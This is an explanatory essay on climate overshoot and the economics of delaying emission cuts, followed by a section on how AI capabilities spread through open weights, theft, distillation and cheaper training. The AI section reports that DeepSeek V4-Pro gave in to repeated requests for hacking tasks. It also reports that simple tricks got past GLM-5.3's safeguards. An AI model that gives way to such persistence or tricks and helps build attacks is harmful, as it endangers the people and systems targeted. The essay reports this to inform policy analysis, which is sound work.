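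In the best path the Climate Action Tracker considers still possible, warming crosses 1.5 °C around 2030, peaks at about 1.7 °C in the 2040s and falls back below 1.5 °C by 2100, ideally to 1.2–1.3 °C. Climate Analytics' *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary* describes the same peak and return, but Climate Analytics is one of the organisations behind the tracker, so the two sources aren't independent.

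The path requires emissions to fall by about 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year from 2035 to 2050. The later rates are well above the 5% a year that Stocker took as the highest economically feasible rate. Governments are far from this path. Their current policies lead to 2.7 °C of warming in 2100. Even if they kept every promise, including their net zero targets, warming would be 1.9 °C in 2100, so it would not have returned to 1.5 °C by then.

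### How much carbon dioxide would people have to remove?

Applied in reverse, the TCRE gives a rough estimate that each 0.1 °C of cooling takes about 220 billion tonnes of net removal, or five years of emissions at today's rate. This is in addition to the removal needed to cancel out continuing emissions.

| Return | Net removal (billion tonnes) | Years of current emissions |
|---|---|---|
| From 1.7 to 1.5 °C | 440 | 10 |
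| From 1.7 to 1.25 °C | 1,000 | 23 |
| From 2.7 to 1.5 °C | 2,670 | 62 |

These amounts are too high if methane cuts provide part of the cooling. Still, the first row is close to the drop in the scenarios that Glen Peters compared, where the median total falls by 410 billion tonnes after net zero.

Novel methods of carbon removal, meaning those other than conventional ones such as planting forests, now offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. At 38.2 billion tonnes a year, half an hour of emissions is about 2.2 million tonnes. Removing 440 billion tonnes in the 50 years after mid-century would mean removing almost 9 billion tonnes a year, about 4,000 times as much as novel methods remove now. Capacity would have to double 12 times to reach that rate. If it doubled every two years, that would take 24 years, so it would get there by 2050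 only if it kept to that pace from the start.

Forests absorb far more at present. New and replanted forests take up roughly 1.9 billion tonnes a year, about half of the 3.8 billion that permanent deforestation releases. If all deforestation stopped and replanting kept its current pace, forests could supply about a fifth of the 9 billion tonnes. That rate would not last indefinitely, because a forest absorbs less as it matures, and fire or clearing can release what it has stored.

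The sums also assume that removing a tonne cools the planet by as much as emitting one warms it. Forster's team considers that likely for a small overshoot, but some modelling studies found that it holds less well for large removals. In flat10MIP, for example, the models ended up at quite different temperatures after all the simulated emissions had been removed. The last row of the table is therefore much less reliable than the first.

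While some of the budget remains, each year of delay means steeper cuts later. Once it is gone, no emission cuts can be fast enough to stay within the limit, and each further year at the current rate adds 43 billion tonnes to what people must remove to get back to it. If removal cost $100 a tonne, removing one year's emissions would cost $4.3 trillion. The Climate Action Tracker treats removal as an addition to emission cuts, not a substitute for them, because ending fossil fuel use sooner leaves less to remove.

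### What cooling would not restore

Some harm depends on how hot it is at the time. Marine heatwave days, when the sea surface is unusually warm for the place and season, averaged 36 a year in 2007–2016 and 58 in 2016–2025, according to Forster's team. If the surface cooled again, marine heatwaves and extreme heat on land should both become rarer.

Other harm stays after the temperature falls. The Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the recent effects of climate change. Cooler summers by 2090 would not reverse those deaths or bring back species that died out during the overshoot.

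Ecosystems may also cross thresholds, at temperatures nobody knows exactly. According to the tracker, 1.5 °C of warming combined with deforestation could already be enough to cause widespread loss of the Amazon rainforest and turn it into something like savannah. If that happened, returning to 1.4 °C might not bring the forest back, and the carbon it had held would already be in the air.

Sea level depends on how long the planet stays warm as well as on how warm it gets, because ice sheets and the deep ocean respond slowly. If two paths both end at 1.4 °C in 2100, sea level could therefore be higher on the one that spent longer above 1.5 °C.

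## When can waiting be right even though damage accumulates?

Waiting can be right even when pollution accumulates and delay does lasting damage. People may learn that the damage is smaller than they feared, and money they don't spend on cutting pollution this year can earn a return elsewhere. Economists generally find that delay makes a fixed temperature limit more expensive to meet, though their estimates vary widely. The prospect of cheaper technology is a weaker reason to wait than it seems, because clean equipment gets cheaper partly as manufacturers gain experience making it.

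### Two kinds of irreversibility

People can't easily remove carbon dioxide once they have emitted it, but an energy company also can't easily recover the money it spends on a wind farm if climate change turns out to be mild. Economists call unrecoverable spending a sunk cost. The OECD's example is fishing fleets, which have one use and can't readily be converted to another.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed two effects of expecting to learn more about the damage against each other. People may want to emit less today in case the harm turns out to be severe, but they may also want to spend less on pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be unnecessary.

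Both motives come from an idea that economists worked out for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied irreversible decisions. A developer can flood a valley for a dam this year or next year, but can't turn the reservoir back into the old valley. Even if the dam looks slightly more valuable on average, it can be better to wait when new information about the valley is coming, because the information is useful only if the valley is still there. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value", and it exists even for people who don't mind risk.

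The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to build a factory. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* explains that a company that can postpone an investment but can't undo it may do well to wait for news about prices and costs. In climate policy, there is therefore option value both in cutting emissions now, which keeps a cooler planet possible, and in waiting, which leaves the money available for other uses.

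### An example with two periods

Suppose a country can spend $60 billion, either now or in ten years, on clean equipment that ends its emissions for good. The emissions are equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and after ten years everyone will know which. If they are harmful, the first ten years of emissions do $40 billion of damage, and all later emissions would do another $200 billion. These amounts already include any discount for the future.

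If the country buys now, it pays $60 billion whether or not the emissions are harmful. If it waits and they are harmless, it pays nothing. If it waits and they are harmful, it suffers $40 billion of damage and then buys the equipment, for a total of $100 billion. The average cost of waiting is $50 billion, so waiting is cheaper.

Suppose the first ten years of emissions would do $100 billion of damage instead. Waiting then costs $80 billion on average, and the country should act first.

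| Cost (billion dollars) | Early emissions may do 40 of damage | Early emissions may do 100 of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, emissions harmless | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, emissions harmful | 100 | 160 |
| Wait, average | 50 | 80 |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Buy now |

Waiting is cheaper when

chance of harm × damage done while waiting < chance of no harm × cost of unneeded equipment

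The left side is the expected loss from irreversible emissions, and the right side is the expected loss from unrecoverable spending. If the potential harm is $40 billion, waiting is cheaper as long as the chance of harm is below 60%, so it can be right to wait even when the emissions are probably harmful. If the potential harm is $100 billion, waiting is cheaper only if the chance of harm is below 37.5%.

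The answer also changes if the country can undo one of the mistakes. In the $40 billion case, suppose the country could resell unneeded equipment for half its price. Buying now would then cost $45 billion on average, which is less than waiting would cost. In the $100 billion case, suppose the country could remove its early emissions for $30 billion before they did any damage. Waiting would then cost $45 billion on average and be the better choice.

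Waiting can also involve sunk costs. If the country spends the ten years building coal plants and would lose $30 billion by scrapping them after bad news, the average cost of waiting in the $40 billion case rises to $65 billion, which makes buying now cheaper. Pfister and Stocker raised the same concern about countries that build fossil-fuel power stations before cuts begin.

This favours waiting only if the country learns something. In the $40 billion case without new information, the country would do best to buy now for $60 billion. Waiting ten years and then buying anyway would cost $80 billion on average, and never buying would cost $120 billion. If the answer took twenty years instead of ten, and damage was the same in both decades, waiting would cost $70 billion on average, again more than the $60 billion for buying now.

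*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure option value. The first is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. In the example, this is $30 billion, the difference between waiting with information and waiting without it. The second is the net value of waiting, which is $10 billion in the $40 billion case. In the $100 billion case, learning is still worth $30 billion to someone who waits, but waiting costs $20 billion more than buying now. The prospect of learning something useful is therefore not enough to justify a delay.

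### When irreversible emissions matter

In the example, the country either buys the equipment or doesn't. Kolstad, and Ulph and Ulph in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), studied the more realistic case in which people choose how much to emit. In each of two periods, emissions bring benefits and add to a stock that causes damage. People learn about the damage before they choose their second-period emissions. The economists asked whether people who expect to learn should emit less today than people who don't. If so, the model has an "irreversibility effect".

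Kolstad found that the irreversibility of emissions matters only if people might later want their emissions to be negative. Suppose they would want to emit 100 units in total if the damage is mild and 60 if it is severe. If they emit 40 units before they learn the answer, they can still reach either total. If they emit 70 and the damage is severe, they have emitted 10 units too many and can't take them back. Each unit emitted leaves less room for later ones in both cases, but irreversibility gives people a further reason to have emitted less only in the second. Investment in pollution control can't be undone either, which is a reason to delay it, since people may regret it whenever the damage turns out to be mild.

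Before Ulph and Ulph, several economists had argued that the prospect of better information called for larger emissions cuts now. They relied on a general theorem by Larry Epstein, which gives conditions that guarantee the irreversibility effect. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of his conditions. The theorem therefore can't establish whether to cut more now, and the prospect of learning may justify either more or less emission today.

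This theory concerns how the prospect of learning should change today's emission cuts. Suppose a country would cut emissions by 30% if it expected to learn nothing, and by 27% if it expected better information. The prospect of learning is then a reason to delay some cuts, but the country should still make nine-tenths of the cuts it would otherwise have made. Times Higher Education went well beyond the theory when it reported this work as finding that emission cuts would be economically damaging and that an increase in emissions might be beneficial.

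The answer also depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain. Many climate models use a welfare formula in which one number, the elasticity of marginal utility, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With that formula, the condition holds only when this number is below 1.

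In the standard formula, one number expresses how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time, and a higher value means a stronger preference. Its standard value in DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate, is 1.45, according to Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2020) in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*. At that value, learning alone is a reason for somewhat less prevention today. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the irreversibility effect is more widespread than economists had recognised, but also finds that it fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption.

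Kolstad's condition, that irreversible emissions call for extra caution when people may later want net removal, is easier to meet now than it was in 1996. The budget for 1.5 °C is nearly gone, so anyone who still wants to return to that limit will probably want net removal later. The remaining budget for 2 °C is about eight times as large, so it would take much worse news to make people aiming for that limit regret this year's emissions enough to want net removal.

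### Why a price can beat a yearly cap

A government can tax each tonne of carbon dioxide or cap the total for the year. A tax fixes the cost of the last tonne that companies cut and lets emissions vary, while a cap does the reverse. If the government knew exactly what cuts would cost, it could get the same result either way. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when it doesn't know, the better choice depends on whether damage per tonne or cost per tonne changes faster as emissions change.

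With a stock pollutant, one year's emissions barely change the total, so the damage per tonne is nearly the same whether that year's emissions are high or low. Newell and Pizer (2003) concluded that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit.

Suppose each tonne does $100 of damage, and the cost of cutting the next tonne starts at zero and rises by $25 for every billion tonnes cut. The government would want companies to cut 4 billion tonnes, and could achieve that with either a $100 tax or a cap. Then suppose each tonne cut costs $50 more than expected. Under the tax, companies cut 2 billion tonnes and stop when the next tonne would cost more than $100. Under the cap, they still cut 4 billion, and pay up to $150 a tonne to prevent $100 of damage. The cap wastes $50 billion that year (half of 2 billion tonnes × $50), while the planet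 warms by an extra 0.0009 °C under the tax.

If cuts instead turn out to be $50 cheaper, companies cut 6 billion tonnes under the tax but only 4 billion under the cap. The cap again loses $50 billion, because companies don't make some cuts that would have been worth making.

The case for a tax is weaker when a cost surprise lasts. If costs stay high for thirty years and the tax stays at $100, the extra emissions add up to 60 billion tonnes, almost half of the remaining budget for 1.5 °C. Berreby, Wang and Wang found in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (2021) that lasting changes in cost matter as much to the choice between a price and a quantity limit as how fast damage and cost change with emissions.

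Newell and Pizer's result is a good argument for flexibility about the year of a cut, but not for delaying climate policy, since companies in the example face a $100 tax from the start.

### What a carbon budget does to the price

A fixed carbon budget also leaves the timing of cuts open, because a tonne cut in 2045 lowers peak warming by about as much as a tonne cut today. Leaving the most expensive cuts until later can therefore be sensible, as long as people do make them.

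The cheapest way to stay within the budget follows a rule that Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 for mines and oil wells. If the carbon price were going to rise more slowly than the interest rate, companies could save money by investing today and paying for the cuts later. If it were going to rise faster, they would gain by cutting sooner. Total cost is lowest when neither move saves anything, which means that the price rises at exactly the interest rate:

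price today = final price × e^(−interest rate × years until emissions reach zero)

The final carbon price is the cost of eliminating the last tonne. If that cost is $500 in fifty years, a 5.5% interest rate gives a price today of $32, and a 2% rate gives $184. So much of the disagreement about how hard to cut emissions now is about the interest rate, which climate science can't determine.

Some earlier economists set the price to rise at the interest rate plus the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the air. Adding a decay rate of 1.38% a year lowers the $32 in the example to $16. Dietz and Venmans (2017), in *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy*, showed that the simple rule is correct once a model represents the ocean's weakening uptake of carbon and doesn't overstate how slowly the planet warms. The warming hardly decays, so there is no reason to add a decay rate.

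The simple rule minimises only the cost of cuts and ignores the damage from warming before the peak. In the published version, Dietz and Venmans (2019) included that damage. Because warming follows emissions so quickly, cuts prevent damage almost immediately, and the best policy includes large near-term cuts. *Cumulative Carbon Emissions and Climate Change* also argues for giving present emissions much more weight than future ones. That is right for total damage, since a tonne emitted earlier warms the planet for longer, but not for peak warming, to which earlier and later tonnes contribute about equally.

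### The dispute over climate inertia

In *Steering the Climate System*, Lemoine and Rudik (2017) argued that following Hotelling's rule makes climate policy needlessly expensive. They reasoned that because the planet warms slowly, governments could delay cuts and emit more in total without passing their temperature limit. In their main calculation for a 2 °C limit, the carbon price stayed near zero until 2075, then rose steeply, peaked and fell.

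In their model, the temperature rises each year by 0.91% of the gap between its present level and the level that the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually cause. If the eventual warming is 3 °C and the planet has warmed by 1 °C, the temperature rises by only 0.018 °C that year. Meanwhile, 1.38% of the extra carbon dioxide disappears each year. Governments could therefore let the concentration go well above the level that would eventually cause 2 °C, and then cut emissions sharply. Natural decay would bring the concentration back down before the temperature caught up.

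Mattauch, Matthews and colleagues (2020) replied in a comment with the same title that this misreads the climate science. The slow response that Lemoine and Rudik relied on occurs when the concentration of carbon dioxide is held fixed. After a burst of emissions, temperature rises within about a decade and then stays roughly level.

In a longer version of the comment, Mattauch, Millar and colleagues (2018) combined 16 models of the carbon cycle with 18 models of warming and added 100 billion tonnes of carbon to each of the 288 combinations. Every combination reached half of its 100-year warming within two years, while the Lemoine and Rudik model took 21. Lemoine and Rudik allowed total emissions of about 850 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100, which would cause about 3 °C of warming according to the IPCC's 2013 report.

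The mistake was common among economists. Lemoine and Rudik had taken both their rates from a 2007 version of DICE. Dietz and van der Ploeg's team simulated the same burst of carbon in several well-known economic models, including DICE, PAGE and FUND, which the US government had used to estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Model | Years from emission to peak warming |
|---|---|
| 256 combinations of climate models | about 10 |
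| DICE, 2013 version | 55 |
| PAGE | 68 |
| Lemoine and Rudik | 92 |
| FUND | 128 |
| DICE, 2016 version | 180 |

Dietz and colleagues varied the lag between emissions and warming while keeping long-run warming similar. The best carbon price in 2020 was $27 a tonne with a lag of about 10 years, $23 with a lag of 56 years and $18 with a lag of 112. A longer lag lowers the price because damage further in the future is discounted more. But the 2016 version of DICE, despite its overly long lag, gave a higher price ($37) than the team's most realistic climate model ($30), because it also overstated long-run warming. Correcting the climate science in an economic model therefore doesn't always raise the price.

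Lemoine and Rudik (2020) replied that their original paper had included a more realistic carbon cycle, which gave a tax path very similar to their critics'. They also maintained that simplifying how they treated temperature had not changed their conclusion. In their new estimate, accounting for inertia lowers the initial tax by 42% and the total cost of emissions cuts by 39%.

The size of that saving depends on the policy used for comparison. In 2017, Lemoine and Rudik compared their policy with one that never lets the carbon dioxide concentration exceed the level that would eventually cause 2 °C of warming. That policy is stricter than it needs to be, because the concentration falls after emissions stop. But Mattauch and colleagues point out that most models of climate targets no longer use such a limit, and many use a carbon budget instead. The budget already accounts for the planet's slow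 response to emissions, so a government that used the slow response as a reason to exceed the budget would be counting the same benefit twice.

In the 2018 version, the critics' own carbon price starts at about $5.60 a tonne, although they write that it "starts high". Rising at 5.5% a year from 2005, it would reach about $22 by 2030, compared with the $50–100 that they cite from major policy reviews. The critics kept Lemoine and Rudik's 5.5% interest rate so that only the climate science would differ. In the appendix to their 2017 paper, Lemoine and Rudik acknowledge that a model without economic growth, like theirs, should strictly use a rate of no more than 1.5%.

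The same appendix contains the more realistic carbon cycle, in which a fifth of all carbon dioxide emissions stay in the air forever. With that change, Lemoine and Rudik also conclude that emissions must eventually fall to zero.

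## Does the spread of AI models accumulate beyond recall?

Nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published the weights, so the spread of models is the closest AI counterpart to carbon dioxide building up in the air. But a copied model does harm only when someone uses it, whereas carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet whatever people do next. The harm a model can do may also shrink as people fix the weaknesses it exploits.

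Diffusion, the spread of an AI capability from its first developer to others, can take only a few months. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. By early September, anyone could download a Chinese model that was nearly as good at building attacks.

### Published and stolen weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through services it controls. This allows the developer to watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls if it publishes the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that people can then remove the safeguards and run copies on unmonitored private systems. The institute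 calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the hacking tasks AISI's testers gave it, they didn't need to undo its training, because it complied after they repeated the request a few times.

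A developer can therefore limit the risk only before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, withheld the weights of its model GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly withholding weights for that reason, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai published the weights within weeks.

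Thieves can also spread a model that its developer meant to keep closed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Even a very large model can fit on a single hard drive. The developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, places it in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 3 terabytes.

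After a theft, the developer can improve its security but can't get the secret back. But a thief has a reason to keep the copy private, so theft may give the capability to one more group rather than to everyone.

### Distillation and published methods

A developer can copy part of a model's ability without having its weights. In distillation, the developer questions a strong "teacher" model and trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, and company and government documents, which found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the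 resulting 10,750 bilingual training examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems. They can close the accounts of people who break the rules, but that only stops those people from collecting more answers. The answers already saved, and the student model trained on them, still exist.

Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the developer of the student model still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for breakthroughs from more advanced companies.

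People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but they can't show how much it has narrowed the gap.

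American companies could slow diffusion by policing their accounts more strictly if the US official is right, but this would achieve much less if the other two are right, because Chinese developers would make most of the same progress on their own. Ability also spreads from Chinese developers to American ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

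Published methods are even harder to withdraw than files, because people remember them and build on them. Leading companies have responded by publishing less, which slows the spread of new methods but does not withdraw those already published. As Pilz and colleagues note, OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4's methods could still spread through leaks, employees who changed jobs and other people having the same ideas.

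### The falling cost of a capability

Other developers can eventually build a similar model from scratch, because training one to a given level gets cheaper every year. If the cost falls threefold a year, then

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ 3ᵗ

A capability that costs $100 million today would cost $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and about $3.7 million after three. Only a few organisations can spend $100 million on training a model, but many could spend $3.7 million.

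Pilz and colleagues give several historical figures for checking the threefold rate. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues also report that the computation available per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. The table converts each figure into a yearly rate.

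| Basis | Yearly fall in cost | $100 million after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 3-fold | $3.7 million |
| GPT-3's performance, 2020–2022 | 3.2-fold | $3.2 million |
| Cheaper chips and better image-recognition methods combined | 3.6-fold | $2.2 million |
| Image recognition, 2017–2021 | 3.8-fold | $1.9 million |

The assumed rate is therefore slightly cautious for those years. The 2026 figures measure the cost of running models rather than training them, and this cost has fallen faster. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

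Those are falls of 2.5-fold and 45-fold. At a threefold fall per year, the drop would be only 1.4-fold over four months and 1.6-fold over five. But AISI used advertised prices, which also depend on how much profit each company wants to make, so the comparison can't show how fast the underlying cost is falling.

Governments can make training more expensive for some buyers by restricting chip sales, and the United States said in November that it would again restrict sales to China. But governments can't undo the improvements in methods that have made training cheaper.

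### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues argue that cheaper training both spreads existing capabilities and creates new ones. More people can reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and every developer, including the leaders, gets better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe had described the same two effects for methods that need less data.

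Suppose three developers have large, medium and small budgets, and a model gains a dangerous ability once its performance passes a certain level. As training gets cheaper, the largest developer reaches that level first, then the medium one and finally the smallest. By then, the largest has developed abilities that nobody else has. So the capability that spreads next year will be greater than this year's, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted next year will cause no more warming than one emitted now.

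The argument implies that if a developer shelves a model it finds too dangerous to release, others will still be able to build something similar a few years later at a fraction of the cost.

Leading developers can lose their advantage on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further progress hardly mattered and smaller developers caught up. But leading developers can also extend their advantage by spending more. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than 20 times the estimated cost of GPT-3.

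If falling cost were the only way for ability to spread, the size of the lag would follow from the two developers' budgets:

lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls to a third each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 2.1 years behind, and one with a hundredth would be 4.2 years behind.

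Actual lags are much shorter. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142.0 on the index. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scores 142.2, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used about an eighth as much computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an eightfold saving would take 1.9 years, but DeepSeek achieved it in three months.

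This comparison covers only one pair of models, and both the index scores and the computation figures are estimates. Still, the difference is too large for the gradual fall in required computation to explain alone. Some of it may come from DeepSeek's own engineering, and some from published methods or distillation.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* used results from 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

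| Source | Published | What it compared | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | about 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 |
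| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that some of these lags are underestimated. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score then overstates how well it handles new problems.

How far open-weight models lag also depends on the type of task. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a single hacking skill. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks but almost seven months behind on the long attack. AISI didn't tune the open-weight models for either test, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

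Open-weight models that lag closed ones by only a few months can also be much less capable. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% in hacking tests by CAISI and AISI, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Closed models had improved sharply that spring, and open-weight models had not yet made the same improvement.

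### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software, from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme named Project Glasswing. The organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything as capable.

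That lead lasted about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that Z.ai's new model was also strong at building exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

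Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so the comparison serves its interests. But Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking, and placed it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The same thing happened in the autumn. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

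Moonshot said it removed hacking data before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This may have weakened the model, but it still matched what the best closed models could do in June.

### Where copies differ from carbon

If every developer stopped publishing weights today, existing copies could still be around in fifty years. The files are as persistent as carbon dioxide by the stopping test, which measures how much harm remains after an activity ends. But the harm they cause may be much less persistent, because it depends on how people use them and how well others are protected.

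Someone who wants to misuse a model first has to run it. The 3 terabytes of weights in a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on one hard drive, but running it takes close to a hundred times the memory of a high-end consumer graphics card. Renting chips by the hour lowers this barrier. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Smaller models also catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

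Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could check who their customers are and shut down models that are causing harm. A person who runs a smaller model at home avoids those checks.

Skill is becoming less of a barrier, because a model that builds exploits by itself does work that once required an expert. Defences are still an obstacle. AISI's simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

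Defences also improve with time. A model that is good at finding flaws in the software of 2026 will find fewer once companies have fixed that software. In the stock equation, the number of copies hardly decays, but the damage each copy can do may fall from year to year. But old models can also become more dangerous, since users can retrain them or connect them to better tools.

Biological risk may be closer to the carbon case. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may struggle to find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. If a model with published weights could help people make such agents, the danger might last as long as copies of it did.

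Each tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming as the last, but a second open-weight model with the same ability as the first adds little to what people can already do. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, attackers could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro from November. Most of the harm from publishing GLM-5.3 is therefore whatever attackers did with it in the two or three months before that.

### The marginal-risk argument

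Defenders of open models have long made similar arguments. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including hacking and biological weapons, and found that most of the research was too incomplete to show how much risk open models added. Open models in 2024 could do far less than those of 2026.

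Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made a similar case after Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert considers this a weakness in the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the longer term, because a month is a short time and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

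Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

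They could both be right about different defenders. A software company with skilled staff can put a new open model to work almost at once. A hospital with old equipment and a small IT department faces the same attackers but is much less able to respond.

A weakness of the marginal-risk argument is that small increases in risk can add up, as carbon dioxide emissions do. One power station's emissions change the temperature too little to measure, but the combined emissions of all power stations matter a great deal. Suppose that each of ten model releases raises the number of serious attacks by 5% compared with the one before. Each increase is small, but together they raise attacks by 63%. Each new model also becomes part of the "existing tools" that people use to judge the next.

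So marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single developer deciding whether to publish, since its rivals may soon publish something similar anyway. It is a poor measure for a government considering industry-wide rules, because those could affect all ten releases. But one government's rules may not reach developers in other countries, in which case they would mostly delay diffusion rather than prevent it.

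### Preparing defences during the lag

If capabilities will spread anyway, the lag is most useful as time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their defences before attackers get similar abilities. Project Glasswing used the lag this way and found 10,000 flaws, which suggests the approach can work at scale. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the update.

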